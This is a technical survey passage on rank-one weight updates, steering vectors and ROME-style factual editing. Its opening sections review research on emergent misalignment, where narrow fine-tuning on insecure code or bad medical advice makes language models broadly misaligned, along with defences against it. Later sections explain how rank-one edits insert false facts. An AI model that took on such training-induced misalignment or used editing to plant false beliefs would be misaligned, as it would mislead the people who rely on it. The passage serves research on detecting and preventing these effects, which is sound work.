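Experiments that hold the rank fixed give better evidence that training finds the broad behaviour partly because it is easier to learn. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code while removing the misalignment direction from the activations, then tested the model without removing it. Of the model's coherent prose answers, 2.0% were broadly misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.4%. A rank-32 adapter could evidently represent most of the narrow skill without the usual amount of broad misalignment.

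*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) also kept the rank at 32 and tried several ways to discourage the broad solution. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B trained on a different set of bad medical advice.

| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8 | 51.7 |
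| With a KL penalty on the medical examples | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| With 5% randomly chosen harmless examples | 4.4 | 52.0 |
| With 5% specially selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 52.4 |

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the medical examples, where the model was supposed to change, so it reduced both narrow and broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to other subjects, and their model kept the narrow behaviour.

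The selected examples removed most of the broad misalignment but none of the narrow kind. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues compared the losses of the original model and several broadly misaligned models on a large set of harmless questions and answers. They kept examples that the misaligned models predicted much worse and filtered out refusals. These examples raise the loss of the broad solution and should barely change the loss of the narrow one. They work this well with no change in rank, as one would expect if training had found the broad solution because it was easier to learn.

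It is puzzling that 5% of harmless data was enough here, because Soligo and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned even though five sixths of its data was harmless. The two teams used different medical datasets. Their harmless data also differed: Soligo and colleagues added good advice on other subjects, while Kaczér and colleagues used a more general collection of requests. The teams may also have judged success differently, since even the random examples left 4.4% of general answers misaligned. Each of Kaczér and colleagues' scores comes from a single run.

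The order in which models learn the two behaviours is also evidence against a simple lack of capacity as the explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code and looked for the last checkpoint at which a model was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned 75% to 100% of the insecure-code skill by that checkpoint, and 93% on average. In DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest models, it came at step 8 of 40. The adapters could therefore hold nearly all of the narrow skill before broad misalignment became visible. Further training made the models broadly misaligned, much as Soligo and colleagues' narrow models reverted when the penalty was removed. But the early checkpoints may already have contained a weak version of the general direction. Scaling up their adapters,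 as Soligo and colleagues did, could test this.

Capacity probably still affects how hard the narrow solution is to learn. The experiments with very few examples suggest this, since a rank-32 adapter could learn 15 to 25 examples narrowly and a rank-one adapter only about four. A higher rank may let training fit more examples individually before a general tendency becomes the easier way to fit them all. That would explain Drake and Eberstadt's results for insecure code without implying that no narrow rank-one solution exists.

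### Other models and datasets

The evidence that misalignment declines with rank comes from one training run per rank in one model. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison between rank 32 and full fine-tuning over four seeds and found the same contrast each time, but did not repeat the runs at other ranks. The rates are also low enough for differences between runs to matter. For rank 32 alone, they range from 3.4% to 5.1% across the experiments.

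The pattern did not appear in smaller models of the same family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so a higher rank had little to reduce. Full fine-tuning on insecure code can also produce broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that other researchers found this in GPT-4o, and they suggest that insecure code may lie closer to misalignment in that model.

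Insecure code often fails to cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found it with both seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one seed but not the other, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on single runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a 2026 benchmark, covers eight open models and thirteen harmful datasets, but it uses one seed and only rank-32 LoRA adapters, so it can't show the effect of rank.

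Small differences between datasets can also change which behaviour seems stable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one and rank-32 adapters on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round did restore the misalignment. Similar differences could have affected Soligo and colleagues' test of continued training, although they did match the structure of their medical and non-medical examples.

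A second comparison across ranks found the opposite trend. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic answers, with one seed for each combination. Averaged over these runs, broad misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning on two other harmful datasets gave rates between 17% and 37%.

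This doesn't directly contradict Drake and Eberstadt, because the models were smaller and two of the three datasets were not code. Nghiem and colleagues also put adapters only on the query and value matrices and trained on 1,000 examples, so the lowest-rank adapters may have learned too little to misbehave. A low rate of broad misalignment can mean that a model learned only the narrow behaviour or that it barely learned at all. Telling these apart requires measuring the narrow behaviour in the same models.

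## Can a single direction rewire several features at once?

Rewiring features means changing which output each one leads to. A rank-one update can swap the outputs of two features, but it usually can't rearrange those of three or more. If the two features were praise and insults, the model would then respond to praise as it used to respond to insults, and vice versa. A constant shift can't make even one swap at the layer where it enters. For example, a vector that makes a model more cautious only raises a feature, which keeps its old connections.

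### Swaps and cycles

Suppose a layer's input represents n features along perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ, and the layer's weight matrix W is the identity, so it passes its input on unchanged. To swap features 1 and 2, the changed layer must send u₁ to u₂ and u₂ to u₁. The corrections, u₂ − u₁ and u₁ − u₂, are parallel, so by the rank condition a rank-one update can make both. Its write vector is u₂ − u₁ and its read vector is u₁ − u₂, which gives a gate of 1 on u₁, −1 on u₂ and 0 on every other feature.

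A constant shift would have to equal both corrections, but they are opposites. Their average is zero, so the best constant shift is zero. Requiring only that output 2 score higher than output 1 on u₁ and lower on u₂ doesn't help, because the two margins would have to move in opposite directions and a constant shift moves them in the same direction.

Cycling three features (u₁ to u₂, u₂ to u₃ and u₃ to u₁) needs the corrections u₂ − u₁, u₃ − u₂ and u₁ − u₃. These add up to zero, so any two determine the third, but no two are parallel. The cycle therefore needs rank two. Two separate swaps also need rank two because their corrections, u₂ − u₁ and u₄ − u₃, are perpendicular. In general, m separate swaps need rank m.

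Rearranging n features in c cycles requires a change of rank n − c, where a feature that stays put counts as a cycle of length one. If P is the matrix that rearranges the features and I is the identity, the required change is P − I. This change sends a vector to zero exactly when P leaves the vector unchanged, which happens exactly when the vector's coordinates are equal within each cycle. One number per cycle specifies such a vector, so these vectors form a c-dimensional space, and the rank is n − c.

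The table applies the rule to ten features. The last column gives the share of the squared error that remains after the best rank-one update.

| Rearrangement | Cycles | Rank needed | Error left at rank one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | 9 | 1 | 0% |
| One cycle of three | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Two separate swaps | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Five separate swaps | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| One cycle of all ten | 1 | 9 | 80% |

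A rank-one update can rearrange perpendicular features exactly only by swapping two of them. Two updates in successive layers can cycle three features if the first swaps features 1 and 2 and the second swaps features 1 and 3.

### When one direction is enough

If a model picks the highest-scoring output, the exact scores don't matter as long as the right output scores highest. Suppose each feature starts with a score of 1 for its own output and 0 for all others. A rank-one update adds the gate times b to these scores. The output with the largest entry in b gains most when the gate is positive, and the one with the smallest entry gains most when it is negative. Any feature that changes its output must therefore move to one of those two. A swap has only two new outputs, but a cycle of three has three and a pair of swaps has four, so a rank-one update cannot produce the cycle or the pair of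 swaps.

A single direction can rewire several features at once if the model already ranks each feature's new output second. In the next table, each new output initially scores slightly lower than the old one, and b = (0, 1, 2).

| Feature | Original scores | Gate | New scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.15 | (1, 1.05, 0.3) | Output 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0.9) | 0.15 | (0, 1.15, 1.2) | Output 3 |
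| 3 | (0.9, 0, 1) | −0.1 | (0.9, −0.1, 0.8) | Output 1 |

This is a full cycle of three with one write vector, but the winning margins are only 0.05 to 0.1, so a model that samples its answers would often still give the old ones.

The count of cycles also assumes that the features are perpendicular, and many related features are not. Switching the case of a letter, for example, swaps 26 pairs of characters, which would need rank 26 if all 52 had perpendicular directions. But suppose the model represents a capital as ℓ + c and the small letter as ℓ − c, where ℓ depends on the letter, c marks the case and the two are perpendicular. Every capital needs the correction −2c and every small letter needs 2c. All 52 corrections are parallel, and one rank-one update switches the case of the whole alphabet. Adding 2c to every character turns small letters into capitals, but it moves capitals to ℓ +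 3c, further from the small letters.

### A swap in an image model

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) study such swaps in *MidSteer* and call them concept switching. The basic operation replaces an activation h with h − 2(s·h)s, where s is a unit vector. This reflection reverses the part of h along s and leaves the rest unchanged. When s = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, it exactly swaps u₁ and u₂. At suitable layers, the operation can become part of the weights.

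They also derive a one-way version that turns one concept into another without turning the second into the first. For two perpendicular features, it keeps the write vector u₂ − u₁ but reads only u₁. The gate is then 1 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, so both features end up as u₂.

They compared the two versions on SDXL, an image generator, changing every layer that brings the text prompt into the image. The table shows how well the images matched the words "horse" and "motorcycle", with higher scores meaning a better match.

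| Change | Horse prompt: horse | Horse prompt: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompt: horse | Motorcycle prompt: motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| One-way | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

The reflection swapped the concepts in both directions, while the one-way change left motorcycles unchanged. The reflection also altered pictures of cows considerably more than the one-way change did. When Gaintseva and colleagues adjusted the reflection for how activations normally vary, most of that side effect disappeared and the reflection still swapped the concepts both ways.

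The evidence from language models is weaker. In an experiment meant to turn toxicity into helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, the one-way change at its highest reported strength cut a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 but left the helpfulness score at 0.117. This looks more like weakening one feature than redirecting it to another. Both experiments also changed many layers, each with its own write vector.

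### Task vectors and two-way tasks

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", which is called in-context learning. A task vector is one layer's activation at the last arrow of such a prompt. When researchers insert it at the arrow of a new prompt without examples, such as "big →", the model often performs the task. The vector is the same for every query, but the query word is still in the prompt, where later attention layers can read it.

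Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts as one example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. They start with a simplified transformer with linear attention, which has to estimate a matrix W from pairs of vectors x and y, where y = Wx. In the basic case, one attention layer estimates W by summing the outer products y xᵀ, so ten examples can give an estimate of rank ten. A blended example has one input x̄, a weighted sum of the original inputs, and one output ȳ, a sum of the original outputs with the same weights. The estimate is then ȳ x̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so every answer is a multiple of ȳ.

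A rank-one map can't swap two vectors x and y unless y = x or y = −x. To swap them, it must output both, and all its outputs lie on one line, so y = cx for some number c. The map then multiplies x by c to get y, and multiplies y by c to get c²x. That must equal x, so c is 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with what they call bijection tasks, which mix a mapping with its inverse. For example, a prompt for switching case contains both "a → A" and "B → b". The table gives the accuracy of task vectors on the mapping, its inverse and the mixture, and the accuracy of ordinary ten-example prompting on the mixture.

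| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Vector, mixed | Examples, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter to capital | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English to Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular to plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The letter-case task gives the clearest result. With the vector, the model handled each direction of conversion almost perfectly on its own, but on the mixture it produced the right letter with the case correct only at chance level. When prompted with examples, it made no mistakes. The translation and word-form results are harder to interpret because prompting scored only 0.52 to 0.80 on the mixtures, so part of the vectors' failure may come from the difficulty of the mixed task.

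The theory predicts that copying and antonyms will be exceptions, copying because y = x and antonyms because y might be close to −x. A simpler explanation for both is that the instruction is the same for every word. "Give the opposite" applies equally to "happy" and "sad", so the model never has to work out which direction applies. The results for antonyms would look much the same even if the representations of "happy" and "sad" were far from opposite.

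Other results from Dong and colleagues fit the conjecture only loosely. In Llama-13B, a task vector scored 85% on word-form tasks, compared with 56% for a prompt with one real example. The vector might have scored higher because it blends ten examples, or because it contains something other than an example. They also tried putting a separate vector at every arrow in prompts that already had a few examples. On bijection tasks, this gained only one to two points over a single vector, which is a smaller gain than we would expect if the shortage of directions were the main obstacle.

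### A rank-one map and a rank-one change

The proposition about exchanging x and y doesn't limit rank-one weight updates. In the theory of task vectors, the rank-one matrix is the whole connection between query and answer, while a weight update is added to a map that usually has high rank already. For example, the matrix that exchanges (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank two, so no rank-one matrix can exchange them by itself, but adding the rank-one matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to the identity produces the exchange.

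So the failures on bijection tasks are evidence only about fixed vectors extracted from prompts. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead added a vector at the last token of the prompt and trained it directly to raise the probability of the correct answer. On seven tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector at a middle layer, average accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 37.8% for extracted vectors and slightly under 80% for prompting with eight examples. Apart from antonyms, none of the seven tasks mixed a mapping with its inverse, so the results leave open whether a trained vector could succeed at switching case.

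A single direction could rewire several features at once by changing a coordinate that the model already uses as a switch. Suppose a later layer computes s(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ measure two features and s is another coordinate, normally equal to 1. Adding a constant −2 to s changes the result to x₂ − x₁, which swaps the roles of the two features. The MLP layers in Llama models multiply vectors coordinate by coordinate, so they can compute products like this. Llama-7B also swaps upper and lower case perfectly when its prompt contains examples, so the network can perform the swap. However, the swap may not depend on a single coordinate that one vector can change.

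On sentiment classification, the trained vectors seem simply to raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" together, while the existing network determines which scores higher. Yang and colleagues approximated the later layers' effect on the vector by a fixed matrix and used it to construct a new vector that should raise both scores. At most layers, the new vector worked about as well as the trained one. A rewiring test would require the model to answer "negative" to praise and "positive" to complaints, which raising both scores equally could not achieve.

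This is also why a gate would add little on such a task. On the sentiment test, which measures how well the model uses a distinction it already makes, a single trained vector in the first layer reached 92.9% accuracy, and a rank-one LoRA adapter on that layer's attention output matrix reached 91.6%.

### Input-dependent changes

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* gives a toy example that needs a shift that depends linearly on the activation. It also compares this kind of shift with a fixed vector in small classifiers across tasks. The input-dependent shift did better when the activation space was constrained and when the task required a more complex transformation. On easy tasks, it needed more data than a fixed vector.

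*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) used a similar set-up and made the tasks harder by packing more features into the same number of dimensions, steering more attributes at once, or giving the steered attribute more possible values. Fixed vectors performed worse as the tasks became harder, while more flexible adapters did so only when data were scarce. With little data, fixed vectors usually did better than the adapters, even on hard tasks. A fixed vector has fewer numbers to learn, so its advantage may come from training rather than from what either method can represent. Neither study tested language models, and both modelled only categorical features.

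The flexible methods in these experiments may use more than one direction, so their success doesn't show that a gate is enough. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) lets the direction vary with the input. It learns a boundary between activations that contain a concept and those that don't, and moves each activation at right angles to the nearby boundary. Unless the boundary is flat, different inputs move in different directions, which no rank-one update to the same layer's output can reproduce.

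Where an adapter reads its input also limits what it can rewire. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares changing a block's weights with applying an adapter to the block's output, which combines the MLP's output with what earlier layers wrote. If both can write the same feature, the adapter redirects it in either case, unless the activation also indicates where the feature came from. A change to the MLP's down-projection can redirect only the MLP's copy.

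Combining LoRA with the output adapters should therefore help on tasks that need such a separation, but the measured benefit is small. Training them together, with their write directions kept perpendicular, gave the highest or joint-highest score in five of nine comparisons, and its lead was never more than 0.6 points.

The output adapters alone came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, across four models and six benchmarks. These adapters were input-dependent and had rank eight in every layer, so the result is weaker evidence for steering than it may seem. Replacing each adapter with one constant vector left the models 1.7 to 4.7 points behind full fine-tuning. Rank-one adapters, which add a gate, were 0.9 to 2.8 points behind and beat the constant vectors in three of the four models.

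The gate mattered most for Gemma-3-1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy was 74.2% with constant vectors, 83.1% with rank-one adapters and 83.3% with full fine-tuning. On ListOps, which tests nested operations on lists, the gate didn't raise Qwen3-4B's score, but a higher rank did. The model scored 65.3% with constant vectors, 63.6% at rank one, 74.0% at rank eight and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. This may be because ListOps requires several features to change in different ways, but the scores alone can't confirm that. Even the rank-one adapters had a separate write vector in every layer.

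### Several traits in one vector

Raising several features at once is easier in principle than rewiring them. If two traits have perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, the vector 2u₁ + u₂ raises both, and the same works for any number of traits. But a single write vector can't vary the mixture. A rank-one update with b = 2u₁ + u₂ always adds twice as much of the first trait as of the second, whatever its gate. Making a model formal in emails and playful in stories would need separate directions at that layer, or later layers that respond differently to the same mixture.

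Even a fixed mixture works poorly in practice. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences in one Qwen and one Llama model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some traits were hard to steer even alone, with rhyme and screenplay style among the least reliable in both models and bullet points and formal tone among the most. Subbiah et al. suggest that traits such as rhyme are difficult because they matter only in certain places, in this case the ends of lines.

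Combining two vectors produced weaker traits, on average, than steering for one trait at a time. Another language model scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100, and the average score fell by 15.7 to 40.1 points, depending on the method and the model. With four traits on summaries and emails, most methods produced little or none of the requested style.

Some of these methods use more than one vector. One adds each trait's vector at a different layer, and two others do the same when the traits work best at different layers. The clearest test of a single direction is the method that rescales every trait vector to length one, averages them and adds the result at a fixed layer. It lowered trait expression by 20 to 40 points with two traits but kept the text coherent, with coherence scores of 76 to 97, compared with 37 to 65 for the other methods.

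Some of this loss comes from steering each trait more weakly. Averaging n vectors gives each trait 1/n of the total strength, and Subbiah and colleagues kept the total fixed at twice the typical length of a trait vector. With two traits, each got about its normal length, and with four it got half. When steering for a single trait, they had searched strengths of roughly one to five times the vector's length. They note that the total probably needs to rise with the number of traits, but stronger steering also tends to make the output less coherent. Overlap between the trait directions doesn't seem to be the only cause, because a method that removed the overlap where two traits shared a layer still lost 16 to 29 points.

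Adding vectors has worked better for short answers. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones. Adding the two vectors turned words like "actor" into ones like "actrice" more accurately than prompting with examples did. Each answer was a single word, and the two changes combined into one consistent request. A long email in several styles has to show each trait at the right moments and still make sense. Subbiah and colleagues' vectors were also computed from averages, with no training on the combined task.

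## How does a rank-one factual edit aim at one input?

A rank-one factual edit targets one subject with a read vector whose gate is 1 on that subject and as close to 0 as possible on ordinary text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). For example, ROME can change the location a model gives for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. It calculates its gate with a formula, whereas most rank-one adapters get theirs from training.

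### A store of keys and values

ROME edits W, the down-projection matrix that produces the output of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of associations, in which the input vector k is a key and the output vector Wk is the value stored under that key. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention layers.) On this view, the key at the last token of "The Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. Later attention layers copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

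Meng and colleagues chose this site using causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL could recall and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the original computation to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer raised the probability by as much as 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The last token isn't always the most important, since for "Mitsubishi Electric" the model relied mostly on "Mitsubishi".

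An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k*. ROME runs the model on several texts that end with the subject, each with a short random beginning that the model generated, and averages the keys at the subject's last token.
2. Find the value v*. ROME replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model gives the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
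3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The first two steps leave the weights alone. The whole edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### The gate with the least leak

The third step is a least-squares problem with a constraint. Let the columns of K be ordinary keys and the columns of V their values, and suppose that W already minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² among all matrices with Ŵk* = v*. The solution is

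Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the second-moment matrix, the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken from tokens of every kind in Wikipedia articles. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the edit, because the constant cancels.

In terms of write and read vectors, the update is b aᵀ with

b = v* − Wk* and a = C⁻¹k*/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

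The gate a·k* is exactly 1, so the output for k* becomes Wk* + b = v*.

The update has rank one even though the problem allows a matrix of any rank. To see why, let Δ = Ŵ − W. Because W already has the smallest error, the extra error that Δ causes is ‖ΔK‖², which is the total squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys. Each row of Δ contributes separately to this total. Row i has to give bᵢ when multiplied by k*, and its products with ordinary keys should be small. If a is the best row for a target of 1, then bᵢa is the best row for a target of bᵢ. All the rows are therefore multiples of a, and Δ = b aᵀ. (A trained W may not minimise the squared error, but the formula still gives the smallest total change on ordinary keys.)

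This read vector also has the smallest mean squared gate on ordinary keys of any read vector whose gate on k* is 1. The mean squared gate is aᵀCa, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (a·k*)² ≤ (aᵀCa)(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The mean squared gate therefore can't be less than 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). It reaches this minimum when a is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, as in ROME.

Suppose keys have two coordinates, with C = diag(4, 0.25) and k* = (1, 1). Ordinary keys are large along the first coordinate and small along the second. Since C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 4) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 4.25, ROME's read vector is about (0.06, 0.94). The table compares it with a constant shift and with a read vector that points along k*, (0.5, 0.5).

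| Key | Constant shift | Read vector along k* | ROME's read vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common input, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Rare input, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Edited subject in other words, (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Mean squared gate on ordinary keys | 1 | 1.06 | 0.24 |

ROME identifies the subject mainly by the second coordinate, where the subject stands out from ordinary text. The read vector along k* leaks slightly more on average than a constant shift, because it responds to the first coordinate, which is large in most keys. ROME leaks less on average but responds more strongly to the rare input.

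If the edit added b for every input, the b that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris would also push it towards "Paris" when someone asks where the Colosseum is.

Real keys have many more coordinates, which makes it much easier for an edit to avoid ordinary text. Averaged over ordinary keys, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of coordinates, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. For a key with this average value, the smallest mean squared gate is 1/6,400, or a typical gate of about 0.01. But a gate of 1 on one token in every 6,400 and 0 on all the others would give the same mean square, so an edit with a low average can still leak strongly on a few similar subjects.

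The edit is also recognisable afterwards, because the new and old matrices differ by a rank-one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this property may reveal which layer someone edited.

### The first tests

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each comes with paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. They tested ROME on 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 records with GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the new answer to the old one for the edited subject, and the old answer to the new one for its neighbours.

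| Model and change | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
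| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects or, with the limit, failed on many paraphrases. ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring subjects in these 2022 tests, losing only 2.7 points on the neighbours in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

These percentages only show which of two answers is more likely. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt but 63 on paraphrases, so the edit was noticeably weaker when the wording changed.

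The edits also affected text the model wrote freely. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME with those from the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

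ROME's accuracy depends heavily on which token it takes the key from. *Everything is Editable* (2024) reports that, on another benchmark, ROME reached 77.9% accuracy on the edited questions and 68.4% on paraphrases when it took the key at the subject's last token. These figures fell to 44.1% and 23.6% when it took the key at the question's last token.

### Leaks onto similar subjects

How much an edit disturbs another subject depends on both the gate and the length of the write vector b. A gate of 0.05 that is harmless when b is short can change an answer when b is long. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours that share the old answer because they expected those neighbours' keys to lie close to the edited subject's. On a different dataset, where the unrelated facts were random, ROME didn't lower accuracy on them. This is consistent with a gate that is small on most text but larger on similar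 subjects.

Edits to newer models leak more into other subjects on a stricter test. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* and later extended it to newer models. They made one edit at a time. The table gives the percentage of right answers, counting an answer as right only if it was the model's top choice. For other subjects, which share the edited subject's old answer, the right answer is the one the model gave before the edit.

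| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Reversed question | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 98.0 | 91.7 | 52.0 | 3.6 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 98.7 | 92.7 | 53.6 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, ROME | 98.1 | 91.5 | 55.5 | 0.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, new fact in the prompt | 98.0 | 93.5 | 88.7 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answers to nearly half of the questions about other subjects. The same model had seemed almost undamaged on CounterFact, so the stricter scoring probably matters more than the use of newer models.

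*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations. In a rank-one edit, if another subject's key is k* plus a small difference d, its gate is 1 + a·d, which stays near 1 unless d lies along a direction the read vector responds to. In the worked example, the rare input (0, 1) lacks the whole first coordinate of k* but still gets 94% of the edit.

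Damage from successive edits adds up. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that after 25 ROME edits, GPT-2 XL retained none of the new facts and none of the answers that should have stayed the same. In *ALOE* (2026), ROME did not fail completely over a longer series of edits to Qwen3-8B, but at most 20% of answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same.

### Other questions about the same subject

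ROME's gate identifies the subject of a prompt but not which fact about it is being requested. In "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by", the model computes the key before it reaches the words that differ, so the gate is 1 in both cases and the update adds the same b. The edit changes only the location if later layers use b to answer questions about location and ignore it for everything else. The KL penalty encourages this, but it covers only one kind of prompt.

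Rank-one factual edits don't always work. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model then generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) measured such damage in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their tests uses questions about properties that the edit should leave alone, such as who Prince's mother is after an edit to his siblings. GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of these questions correctly after a ROME edit, though it had answered all of them correctly before the edit, so the edit had disturbed most of what the model knew about the subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that ROME and related methods are especially prone to this problem, which it calls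 "subject-related overfitting".

Words before the subject change the key, which can make the gate too weak on a question about the edited fact itself. In the worked example, different wording halved the second coordinate of the key, and the gate fell to 0.53. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) links failures to recall an edited fact to such shifts when an instruction accompanies the question, and proposes a method that drops the constraint based on C. In the worked example, dropping C raises the gate on the reworded subject from 0.53 to 0.75, but it also raises the gate on the common input from 0.06 to 0.5. A method without C therefore needs some other way to protect ordinary text. The paper reports that its method leaves unrelated knowledge stable.

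### Reversed questions

Editing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England" hardly ever changes a model's answer to "What is the capital of England?" In Xu and colleagues' tests, ROME succeeded on about 0.2% of such reversed questions in Llama 3 8B. In one example, after an edit to make the model say that Geoffrey Chaucer wrote *The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton*, it still named Arthur Conan Doyle when asked who wrote that story.

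The edit fails on the reversed question because its read vector matches the key of "Paris", which that question doesn't contain. Even if the read vector matched "England", the write vector would not help, because ROME optimised it to make the model output "England", not "Paris". Meng and colleagues acknowledged from the start that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing both takes two edits.

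When the question names both places, as in "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", the gate can open at "Paris". After the edit, Llama 3 8B gave the desired answer, "yes", in 34.9% of cases, up from none. An edit that only made the model more likely to say "yes" could also have raised this score.

Ordinary fine-tuning fails in the same way, succeeding on only about 0.3% of reversed questions in Llama 3 8B. Putting the new fact and worked examples in the prompt raised the rate to 51.8%, so the model can often reverse a fact it has just read.

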